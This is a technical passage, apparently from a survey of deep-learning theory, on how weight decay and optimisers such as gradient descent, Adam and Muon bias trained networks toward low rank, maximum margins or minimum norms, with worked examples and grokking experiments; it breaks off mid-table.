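Weight decay can also lower the rank of a matrix that is not part of a product. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, start from the observation that in a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example has rank at most 1. A batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B. They write the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the factor ½, so each step shrinks the weights by 1 − 2ηλ. After n further steps,

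W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_(T−n) + (gradients from the last n batches)

The gradient term has rank at most Bn, and the older weights fade exponentially. Once the weight norm has settled down, the matrix, rescaled to norm 1, is within ε of some matrix of rank at most

B log(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

For convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to many patches of an image, the bound is multiplied by the number of patches. This theorem needs no assumption about the data or how well the network fits them, unlike earlier theorems, which described global minimisers.

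The bound is usually too loose to be a useful estimate of the rank. Galanti and colleagues illustrate it with a network 10,000 units wide, trained with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.3, which is already a coarse approximation, the bound is about 7,100. With B = 16 and λ = 0.0005, it rises to about 300,000, far more than the width of the layer.

It does correctly predict whether the rank rises or falls. In experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, Galanti and colleagues counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. The average count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay (λ = 0), batch size had little effect on the count. They found similar patterns in several other architectures.

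### Stationary points and merged networks

A different approach is to look at the points where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. At such a stationary point, every weight matrix satisfies

λW = −∂L/∂W

so the matrix inherits the structure of its gradient. In a deep linear network with one output number, the gradient for each matrix has rank 1, and so every weight matrix must have rank 1 or be zero. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, prove this and a weaker result for ReLU networks trained with logistic loss. The weaker result concerns the stable rank, which they define as the Frobenius norm divided by the largest singular value. It is low when a few singular values dominate. For a non-zero global minimiser, the average of 1/(stable rank) over the layers is at least √λ.

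At λ = 0.0001, this guarantees only that a kind of average stable rank is at most 100. A matrix with 100 columns cannot have a stable rank above 10, so the guarantee does not constrain it. The bound tightens when the training loss is low. In a small experiment with two hidden layers of ten units, the average of 1/(stable rank) rose with λ even when the network misclassified many of its training examples, so low rank is not a sign that a network has learned its task.

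Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also used weight decay to explain when two networks can be merged by adding their weights. Suppose each has one hidden ReLU layer with weights W and W′, and both share fixed output weights. Every gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of the hidden matrix, so the second network's weights consist of a combination of its own training inputs and what remains of its starting weights. If an input x from the first task is perpendicular to all the second task's inputs, that combination has no effect on x. Weight decay removes the rest. After t steps, adding W′ changes the first network's output on x by at most

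‖W′₀x‖(1 − ηλ)ᵗ + ε(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)/λ

where W′₀ holds the second network's starting weights and ε is the largest overlap between x and the second task's inputs, measured by the absolute inner product.

In their main experiment, the inputs of the two tasks were orthogonal, so ε was 0. They trained networks with two hidden layers for 100,000 steps with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. Over that many steps, weight decay alone multiplies the starting weights by about 0.00005. The merged network had a low loss on both tasks. Merging failed when the decay was too weak or when the two networks had learned different labels for overlapping inputs. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, were similar.

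Near-orthogonality gives much less protection than exact orthogonality when λ is small. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the second term of the bound approaches 100. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori attribute successful merging to low rank, but their proof for ReLU networks does not require it. The proof only requires that each task's weights produce little or no response to the other task's inputs, and a weight matrix can meet that condition while having high rank on the space spanned by its own task's inputs.

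### Moderate and excessive decay

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked singular values in four kinds of network, trained to classify images, generate images, recognise speech and model language. Yunis measured the logarithm of effective rank, a smooth count of singular values that equals k when k of them are equal and the rest are zero. The weight decay coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.1 for the image classifier and from 0 to 10 for the others.

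Moderate decay lowered the effective rank in all four cases. Too much decay made the weights collapse towards zero, and the strength at which this happened varied with the network and the task. Yunis suggests that large singular values survive moderate decay because they contribute most to lowering the loss. In support of this, deleting the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except the last kept performance close to the full network's.

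### Whether low rank needs explicit decay

Some experiments suggest that low-rank weights depend on weight decay. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compared four decay strengths on one regression dataset. Only the strongest, λ = 0.001, aligned the weights with their input features, which the paper takes to imply low-rank weights. But even without decay, the features lost most of their variation unrelated to the target. Galanti and colleagues also found little low-rank bias in runs without decay, although their theorem cannot prove that decay is necessary. The theorem gives only an upper limit on rank, and although it gives no limit at λ = 0, the rank could still be low.

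Xu and colleagues have a more direct argument for networks that start with large weights. In a simple case, the loss is x₁², each coordinate is a product of trained factors, and training starts at (1, 1). The loss does not depend on x₂, so without weight decay x₂ stays at 1. Weight decay with any positive λ eventually shrinks it to zero. Their theorem extends this to other losses with a minimum at zero, if the updates from the loss stay within a fixed, lower-dimensional space.

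This shows that weight decay can be needed to remove what remains from the starting weights. An L2 penalty on x₂ itself would also remove that remainder, so this is not evidence for the special effect of products. The argument is also about individual coordinates being zero, not the rank of a matrix.

Low-rank solutions do not always require a weight penalty. Matrix factorisation without a penalty can find them when the starting weights are small. The data also affect rank. Yunis found that, among image classifiers trained without weight decay, those trained on true labels had lower-rank middle layers than those trained on random labels.

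### Lower rank and better generalisation

Most of the evidence shows only that lower rank accompanies better generalisation. Galanti and colleagues found that, among networks that fitted all the training data, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. But smaller batches also make the gradients noisier, which could improve accuracy independently of rank. Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal. Yunis reports a rough correlation between lower rank and a smaller gap between training and validation loss, but the correlation breaks down when weight decay is strong enough to ruin performance.

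Weight decay also changes several things at once. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained language models with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. For a Llama-2 model with a billion weights, a decay of λ = 0.5 gave the lowest validation loss before fine-tuning, but λ = 1 gave the best results afterwards. They offer three possible reasons: the effect of decay on the attention matrices, representations that are easier to separate, and less overfitting. Their experiments do not show how much each contributes.

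Lowering the rank directly is a better test. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) replaces ordinary weight decay, which multiplies every singular value by the same factor, with a rule that subtracts roughly the same amount from each, so small singular values shrink proportionally faster. In a language model with 257 million weights, this cut the effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, which made the model easier to compress, but it also raised the validation loss by 1.10%.

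The result was different when the training labels contained errors. Andriianov and colleagues trained small networks on 3,000 images of handwritten digits and randomised up to 60% of the labels. At the highest noise level, the new rule gave up to 17.8 percentage points more accuracy on clean test images than ordinary decay. The gain was up to 4.6 points for a pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify text, with both methods penalising the change from the pretrained weights. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a causal test, and it suggests that a low-rank penalty helps when there are wrong labels to memorise. However, the rule changes the size of the weights as well as their rank. The comparison also used the final network after a fixed number of passes through the data, so part of the gain may come from slower memorisation.

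## What the optimiser selects with no penalty

Training without a penalty also selects between interpolating solutions. In the three-weight model, with its single training input (1, 1, 1) and target 3, the gradient of the loss is

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3) × (1, 1, 1)

so each step changes all three weights by the same amount. From zero, gradient descent ends at (1, 1, 1), the minimum-norm solution. From (3, −1, 0), where the weights add up to 2, each weight has to rise by a third, and training stops at (3.33, −0.67, 0.33). That solution fits the training example just as well, but on the input (2, 5, 1) it outputs 3.67 instead of 8.

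### Linear regression: the solution nearest the start

In linear regression, the gradient from one example is a multiple of that example's input. Training can therefore change only the part of the weight vector that is a combination of training inputs. The part perpendicular to all of them keeps its starting value. If the loss reaches zero, the final weights are the interpolating solution with the smallest distance ‖w − w₀‖ from the starting weights w₀.

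*Deep Learning Theory Through the Lens of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, 2024) proves this for any batch size and any sequence of learning rates, as long as the loss converges to zero. In linear regression, then, the solution that training finds depends on the starting weights, and not on the learning rate or the gradient noise. The nearest solution is also the minimum-norm solution only if the starting weights have no perpendicular part, as when they are all zero. In the example, the perpendicular part of (3, −1, 0) is (2.33, −1.67, −0.67), and training leaves it unchanged. An L2 penalty would have shrunk it to zero.

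The choice of solution can matter a great deal. Pesme also proves, under mild conditions on the data, that when there are fewer examples than weights, some interpolating solutions have arbitrarily large expected error on new inputs.

### Linear classification: the start is eventually forgotten

With cross-entropy, no finite weights minimise the loss once the classes are separable, and the weights keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction they grow in. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and flip the sign of every input in the negative class, so that a correct answer always means a positive score w·x. Near-perfect classifiers have almost the same cross-entropy as the simpler loss e^(−w·x), for which each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

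Σ e^(−w·xₙ) xₙ

to the weights. Let u be any weight vector that classifies every example correctly. Every term in the sum has a positive inner product with u, so the sum is never zero and training never comes to rest. The loss goes to zero, which requires every score, and so the weight norm, to go to infinity.

As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the sum. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the lower one has a coefficient about 150 times as large. Doubling the weights raises this ratio to about 22,000. Late in training, each update is therefore almost entirely a positive combination of the lowest-scoring inputs. Because the norm grows without limit, these updates eventually outweigh the starting weights, and the direction of the weights approaches a non-negative combination of the inputs with the smallest gap. This is the KKT condition for the maximum margin,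 and for a linear classifier a KKT point is always the global optimum.

Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The result holds from any start and for any learning rate small enough for training to converge. The limiting direction is also the one that a vanishing L2 penalty selects.

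The logarithm makes convergence very slow. Suppose the inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so that the maximum-margin direction is (0.5, 1), and training starts at (3, 0). With very small steps, the weights are

w₁ = ½ log(e⁶ + 4t)

w₂ = log(1 + t)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

| t | Training loss | w₁/w₂ | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
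| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.576 | 0.867 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.550 | 0.876 |
| 10¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.525 | 0.885 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.894 |

A run started at (0, 0) has a ratio of 0.575 at t = 10,000, so by then the starting point has little effect. The remaining error shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the norm of the last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights also make the network more confident in its wrong answers. Stopping when the held-out loss rose would have missed the gain in accuracy. That gain is small, though, and the theorem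 does not cover a network whose layers all train together.

The limit depends on the loss function as well as the optimiser. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that gradient descent on linear networks of any depth reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses that fall off faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

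### Homogeneous networks: only a KKT point

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the argument to networks whose output scales with a fixed power a of the weights, including deep ReLU networks without bias terms. They track a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

log(1/L(w)) / ‖w‖^a

where L(w) is the sum of e^(−gap) over the training examples. The example with the smallest gap dominates this sum, so for n examples the smoothed margin differs from the true one by at most log(n)/‖w‖^a, which vanishes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li prove that once the loss is low enough for every example to be in its right class, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. Since it cannot exceed the largest achievable margin, it converges, and the direction of the weights approaches a KKT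 point of the margin problem.

The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary steps, it requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth.

The small-λ theorem of Wei and colleagues guarantees the maximum margin, but only for a global minimiser, which training may not find. Without a penalty, the theory guarantees only a KKT point. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, one of which starts inactive on both inputs, the inactive unit now keeps its starting weights instead of shrinking. The other unit grows without limit, so the inactive unit's share of the norm tends to zero, and the weights converge in direction to the same inferior solution. Vardi and colleagues also show that in two-layer linear networks without shared weights, a KKT point is a global optimum if no hidden unit has all-zero weights.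 In the corresponding ReLU networks, a KKT point is a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example, but it may not be a global one. Neither guarantee extends to convolutional networks, which share weights.

Convergence is also slower in deeper networks, because the norm grows only as (log t)^(1/a). Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising at the end but had reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops long before that, so the limiting direction may be a poor guide to the weights people actually use.

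### Starting scale: lazy and rich regimes

In regression, the start has a lasting effect, and in networks with more than one layer its size matters even if the network initially outputs zero. One of the earlier examples was the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, trained on the input (2, 1) with target 2. A very small L2 penalty on the factors selects (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0). Pesme analyses gradient flow on such models without a penalty, starting from uᵢ = √2·α and vᵢ = 0. Both weights are then zero at the start, whatever the value of α. For this example, Pesme's formula gives the following solutions:

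| Starting scale α | Final (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.996, 0.007) |
| 0.1 | (0.965, 0.069) |
| 1 | (0.811, 0.379) |
| 10 | (0.800, 0.400) |

The solution approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm as α goes to zero, and the one with the smallest L2 norm as α grows. Gradient descent also finds the smallest-L2-norm solution when it trains w₁ and w₂ directly, starting from zero.

The reason is that each weight changes at the rate

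dwᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ∂L/∂wᵢ

At α = 10, each uᵢ starts at 14.14 and barely changes, so the factor in brackets stays near 200 for both weights. Training then follows the same path as direct training, only faster. This is the lazy regime, in which the internal features stay close to their starting values. At α = 0.01, the factor starts near zero. The first weight has the larger gradient, so it grows sooner, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger. It fits the example before the second weight has grown much, by which time u₁ has grown about 70-fold. This is the rich regime, in which the features change substantially.

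Sufficiently wide networks can also train lazily. Lyu and Li note earlier findings that such networks behave like linear models when started from suitable weights, and settle at a global minimum near those weights. The rule for linear regression then applies approximately, with the network's random starting features in place of the inputs.

Small initial weights therefore favour sparse solutions, much as a penalty on the factors would, while large initial weights do not. In separable classification the effect of the initial scale eventually disappears, according to Soudry and colleagues, but training may end well before then.

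### Matrix completion: every norm grows while rank falls

In matrix completion, the task is to predict the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a product of two matrices on such problems and found that gradient descent from small starting weights tended to produce low-rank solutions, even though the product could represent any matrix. They conjectured that this procedure converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which a very small L2 penalty on the factors also selects.

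Later experiments by Arora and colleagues cast doubt on the conjecture. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) reports that it held when many entries were known. With fewer known entries, gradient descent found solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then proved that no norm can explain the result in general. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with one unknown entry x:

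| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The determinant is −1 for every x, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0, both are 1, and the nuclear norm has its minimum of 2. At x = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1. The nuclear norm has risen to 10.2, but the effective rank has dropped from 2 to 1.06. The exact rank is 2 for every x, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as x goes to infinity.

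Gradient flow can push x in that direction because it never changes the sign of the determinant. Suppose the product of the factors has a positive determinant at the start. During training, its entries must then satisfy

W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁

As the known entries approach their targets, the right-hand side approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so W₁₁ must grow without limit. When W₂₂ is 0.01, for example, W₁₁ must be above 100. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. Under common random initialisations, the determinant starts out positive half the time, and making the starting weights smaller does not change its sign.

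The effect is less extreme but still present if the known 0 is changed to 0.1. The nuclear norm is then smallest at x = 0.1, but a start with a positive determinant leads to x = 10 or more. The matrix has rank 1 only at x = 10.

Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent on factorised models is better described as lowering rank than as minimising a norm. Their theorem assumes that the starting factors are balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, though they extend it to approximately balanced starts. Their proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two factors and a special start, and they rely on experiments for other cases. Their experiments on tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) also produced low-rank solutions.

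### Other optimisers, other norms

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Other optimisers in effect measure step length differently, and this changes which margin they maximise.

For Adam, the relevant length is the largest entry of the step. Suppose a linear classifier has one training input, (2, 1), in the positive class. The gradient for w₁ is always twice the gradient for w₂, so gradient descent from zero moves along (2, 1). Adam's rescaling of each weight's gradient cancels the factor of 2, so it moves along (1, 1). On the new input (1, −1.5), weights of (2, 1) give a score of 0.5 and weights of (1, 1) give −0.5, so the two classifiers assign it to different classes. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam converges to the largest margin achievable when no weight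 may exceed 1 in size.

That proof assumes that each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, Adam can instead reach the same Euclidean maximum margin as gradient descent, for example when every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Each example's gradient then has the same size in every weight, so Adam divides all the weights' updates by the same number, and the updates stay proportional to the average gradient. On other datasets, the margin that Adam maximises depends on the data. Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, maximises the largest-entry margin at any batch size.

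Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that developers have begun to use for large language models. It sets all the non-zero singular values of each update to 1, at least approximately in practice, which corresponds to measuring steps by the spectral norm, the largest singular value. If the gradient is always proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent from zero produces singular values in that ratio, while Muon makes them equal. A nuclear-norm limit would leave only the first entry non-zero. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) reports that Muon with exact singular values of 1 reaches the largest spectral margin on linear problems, but that Muon can lose this bias in favour of the Frobenius margin. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that in two-layer linear networks, gradient descent from a small start learns the components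 of the target one by one, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to networks with several layers. With a decaying learning rate, Adam and Muon are biased towards KKT points of the margin problem for their respective norms. As with gradient descent, these points need not be global optima. The result also assumes a smooth network, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

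Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, not its weights. With infinitely small steps and under mild conditions, it follows the same path through the space of functions however the model is parameterised. Writing each weight as a product of factors therefore no longer favours sparse solutions. Kerekes and colleagues tested this on a classification task with 1,000 input coordinates, only 20 of which mattered. With fewer examples than coordinates, gradient descent on products of two or three factors reached up to 90% test accuracy, while natural gradient descent did no better than chance. Producing the sparse solution therefore required an optimiser that responds to the parameterisation, as well as the factored architecture.

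Natural gradient descent has one advantage over the minimum-norm solution. When there are at least as many examples as input coordinates, changing an input's units does not normally change the function that natural gradient descent learns.

### What AdamW's decay adds

AdamW's limit of about 1/λ on each weight follows from its update rule, w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηr, where the ratio r of averaged gradients is usually no larger than 1 in size. If a weight is at most 1/λ in size before such a step, then afterwards it is at most

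(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

so it stays within the bound. The bound is approximate, because r can briefly exceed 1 when a large gradient follows a run of small ones. According to Chen and colleagues, a similar analysis for Muon with weight decay gives a limit of 1/λ on the spectral norm of each matrix.

An L2 penalty has a different effect because it balances λw against the loss gradient, while AdamW balances λw against the rescaled gradient. The regression example with input (2, 1), target 2 and trained weights w₁ and w₂ shows the difference. Adam's ratio is the same for both weights, apart from the tiny constant ε, so AdamW changes w₁ − w₂ only through weight decay, which shrinks it. If training continues for long enough and keeps the example fitted, the weights approach (0.67, 0.67), the interpolating solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. The L2 penalty instead selects (0.8,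 0.4).

The limit of 1/λ on each weight does not explain this choice, because both solutions are well inside it at the typical λ = 0.1. The limit restricts the fit only when λ exceeds 1.5, where two weights of at most 1/λ are too small to produce an output of 2.

### Where penalty and optimiser agree

The table compares plain gradient descent with the global minimiser under a very small L2 penalty.

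| Problem | Very small L2 penalty | Gradient descent, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Minimum-norm solution | Interpolating solution nearest the start |
| Separable linear classification | Maximum-margin direction | Same direction, from any start |
| Homogeneous classifier | A maximum-margin direction | KKT point of the margin problem |
| Regression, each weight a product of two factors | Smallest L1 norm | Smallest L1 norm from a tiny start, smallest L2 norm from a huge one |
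| Razin and Cohen's matrix | x = 0 | x goes to infinity from half of random starts |

Separable linear classification is the only setting where the penalised and unpenalised solutions always agree, so a large margin in a trained linear classifier is not evidence that a penalty produced it. In regression, an experimenter can distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of the optimiser by varying the initial weights, because the penalised minimiser does not depend on them.

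Lyu and Li's theorem comes closest to realistic networks, since it allows many layers and convolutions. It does not cover bias terms, although the normalised margin also rose in their experiments with networks that had them. Golbari and colleagues found that one of the KKT conditions is useful beyond homogeneous networks. When they write a trained classifier's weights as a weighted sum of gradients from candidate examples, the examples with large coefficients tend to come from the training set. But the same condition holds with weight decay, so we cannot tell from this method's success whether weight decay or the optimiser alone produced the weights. The method's success also does not show that the margin is large.

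Most of these theorems assume that training fits every example. Pesme points out that large language models have training sets too big to fit completely, so the theorems do not directly apply to these models.

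## How long a small penalty takes to act, and what grokking shows

In the three-weight model, training without a penalty from (3, −1, 0) ends at (3.33, −0.67, 0.33). With a very small L2 penalty, training from the same start first heads towards that solution and then drifts towards the minimum-norm one, (1, 1, 1). The drift takes longer as λ gets smaller.

When the steps are very small, gradient descent on the penalised loss follows

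dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. In the three-weight model, this equation splits in two. The sum of the weights, s, changes at the rate 9 − (3 + λ)s, so it comes close to 3 within about two time units. What remains is how far each weight lies from the average of the three. The loss has no effect on these differences, and the penalty multiplies them by e^(−λt). At λ = 0.001 they halve every 693 time units, which is 69,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

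| Time t | Output on the training input (target 3) | Output on (2, 5, 1) (true sum 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 4.08 |
| 693 | 3.00 | 5.83 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 7.41 |
| 5,000 | 3.00 | 7.97 |

The model fits its only training example by t = 2 but takes thousands more time units to add other numbers correctly, which is grokking on a very small scale.

### A fast fit and a slow slide

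Boursier and colleagues prove that training has the same two phases for a much wider class of losses. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the weights stay bounded in unpenalised training, which then converges to a point. They also assume that the stationary points near it form a smooth surface of local minima, and that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction off the surface.

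Under these assumptions, the penalised path approaches the unpenalised one over any fixed stretch of time as λ → 0. To see the second phase, they switch to a slower clock, τ = λt. On that clock the path approaches a curve that starts where unpenalised training ends and obeys

dw/dτ = −P(w)w

Here P(w) keeps only the part of a vector that points along the surface, so the curve follows the direction that reduces the norm fastest without leaving the surface.

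Musat, who proved a similar result at about the same time, gives a geometric explanation. Close to the zero-loss surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the surface. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, partly perpendicular to the surface and partly along it. The loss gradient cancels the perpendicular part once the weights have moved a small distance off the surface, proportional to λ. Nothing opposes the part along the surface, so the weights slide at a speed proportional to λ, and sliding any given distance takes a time proportional to 1/λ. Musat also trained small two-layer networks on modular addition and compared their updates with the norm-reducing direction along the surface. The two agreed best while the test loss was falling.

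The slide can stop at any KKT point of the problem of minimising the norm on the surface, so it may not reach the minimum-norm solution. Boursier and colleagues show that if the curve ends at a strict local minimum of the norm, training with a small enough λ ends close to that minimum.

The assumptions exclude separable classification, where the weights grow without limit, and ReLU networks, which are not smooth. The theorem also does not cover test data, so the slide need not improve test performance. For example, it may only balance the norms of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which lowers the total norm without changing the function the network computes.

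### Why the order of the limits matters

It is tempting to treat a vanishingly small penalty as no penalty at all, or to assume that training with one always ends at the minimum-norm solution. Each is right for one order of limits. If λ goes to zero first, at a fixed time, then e^(−λt) goes to 1 and the penalty has no effect. Letting the training time go to infinity afterwards does not bring it back. If the time goes to infinity first, e^(−λt) goes to 0 for any positive λ, however small. In the three-weight model,

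λ → 0 first, then t → ∞: (3.33, −0.67, 0.33)

t → ∞ first, then λ → 0: (1, 1, 1)

Results about the minimisers of the penalised loss take the limits in the second order. Real training uses a single λ and stops at a finite time, so the product λt determines how far the weights have slid. Halving λ and training for twice as long therefore leaves the model in nearly the same place. At λt = 1, the differences between the three weights are still 37% of their starting values, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.00001.

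### Matrix completion with a small penalty

Boursier and colleagues tested the theory on matrix completion. They generated a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, revealed half of its entries, and trained a product of two factors with ten columns each, using λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. The factors' entries started at a typical size of 1, well above the small values that favour low rank without a penalty.

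The training loss dropped quickly, and by t ≈ 1 the singular values of the product had settled at large values. At this point the model fitted the entries it had seen but predicted the others badly. Later, all but three of the singular values decayed towards zero. By t ≈ 10,000, or about a million steps, the product matched the true matrix.

Boursier and colleagues put the start of the decay at t ≈ 100 in one place and at t = 1/λ = 1,000 in another. Both are reasonable because the decay is gradual. A quantity that shrinks as e^(−λt) has lost about 10% of its size by t = 100 and 63% by t = 1,000. Their theorem does not fully cover this run, because they prove that the solutions form a smooth surface only for wider factors and away from certain degenerate points, which they leave to future work.

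A ReLU network with 100 hidden units, which the theorem does not cover either, behaved similarly. It was trained on ten points from a curve that was the sum of three ReLU units. Its training loss was almost zero by t = 1, but the fitted curve was wrong between the points. By t ≈ 100,000 the network had a much lower norm, a curve with few kinks and a much lower test loss.

In both experiments, the low-norm solution was good because the researchers had generated the data from the kind of simple rule that the penalty favours.

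### Grokking on modular addition

Researchers usually study grokking on modular addition, adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 possible input pairs, and researchers train the network on only some of them. Power and colleagues drew attention to grokking in 2022 with tasks of this kind.

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay, λ. They trained a one-layer transformer on half the pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten random seeds for each λ. They counted a run as having grokked when its accuracy on the held-out pairs passed 99%.

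| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grok | Squared norm when training accuracy reached 99% | Squared norm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
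| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

The failures at λ = 0.001 and 0.01 are weak evidence that these networks would never grok, because the runs lasted only 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by just 14% over that many steps. If the number of steps to grok is inversely proportional to λ, grokking at λ = 0.01 would take about 127,000 steps.

The total number of steps fell only sixfold between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, but this total includes the time spent fitting the training data, which weight decay doesn't shorten. Based on the reported figures, the wait after fitting was roughly 12,100, 4,200, 2,100 and 1,000 steps for the four values of λ. Multiplying each wait by its λ gives 1,210, 1,260, 1,070 and 990, so the wait is roughly proportional to 1/λ, as in the slow phase. This is only an analogy, since the experiment used classification and AdamW, and λ = 1 is not small.

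Truong and colleagues explain the wait by the time that the norm takes to fall. A quantity that shrinks by a constant factor per step takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the total reduction, so they predict a wait of

log(squared norm when fitted / squared norm after grokking) / (rate of shrinkage per step)

Over 49 runs with seven values of p, the predicted and actual waits had a correlation of 0.91. The prediction requires the weight norm after grokking. A version that uses only what is known once the network has fitted the training data was off by 35% on average.

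Truong and colleagues' explanation of the rate is less convincing. At λ = 1, the squared norm approached its final level at about 0.14% per step. They expected 0.1% from weight decay and attribute the difference to Adam. But shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks the squared norm by 0.2%, so the norm fell more slowly than it would have under weight decay alone. The loss gradient was probably offsetting part of the decay.

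The grokking time t also depended on the learning rate, although the theory of very small steps predicts that it should not. At λ = 1, t rose from 1.7 at a learning rate of 0.002 to about 10 at 0.0001.

Strong decay caused a different kind of failure. At λ = 2, the networks fitted the training data at a squared norm of about 600, and only three of ten grokked, taking more than 40,000 steps on average. Truong and colleagues say that decay this strong leaves no gap between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions, so nothing drives the transition. Their figures also show that a low norm is not enough for generalisation. Networks trained with λ = 0.1 and 0.3 generalised at squared norms of 1,942 and 970, well above the 600 at which most of the λ = 2 networks failed to generalise.

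### Holding the norm fixed

Varying λ changes the whole course of training, so the sweep cannot isolate the effect of the norm. An overlapping group, Truong, Doan and colleagues, controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). They trained a small fully connected network without normalisation layers on 40% of the pairs for p = 59, using AdamW with λ = 1. Their threshold for grokking was lower, at 90% accuracy on held-out pairs.

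Without intervention, this network's norm rose while it memorised the training pairs, then fell under weight decay. Grokking came when the norm had fallen to about 55, and this value barely changed when the researchers trained on between 30% and 65% of the pairs. In separate runs at λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed near 49. These results suggest that the network has to reach a particular norm before it can generalise.

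The intervention showed that it does not. Once the network had memorised the training pairs, the researchers rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. They ran 16 seeds at each setting, and the network grokked at every norm they tried. The table gives the median number of steps for the lowest and highest of their four learning rates.

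| Held norm | Multiple of the usual value | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
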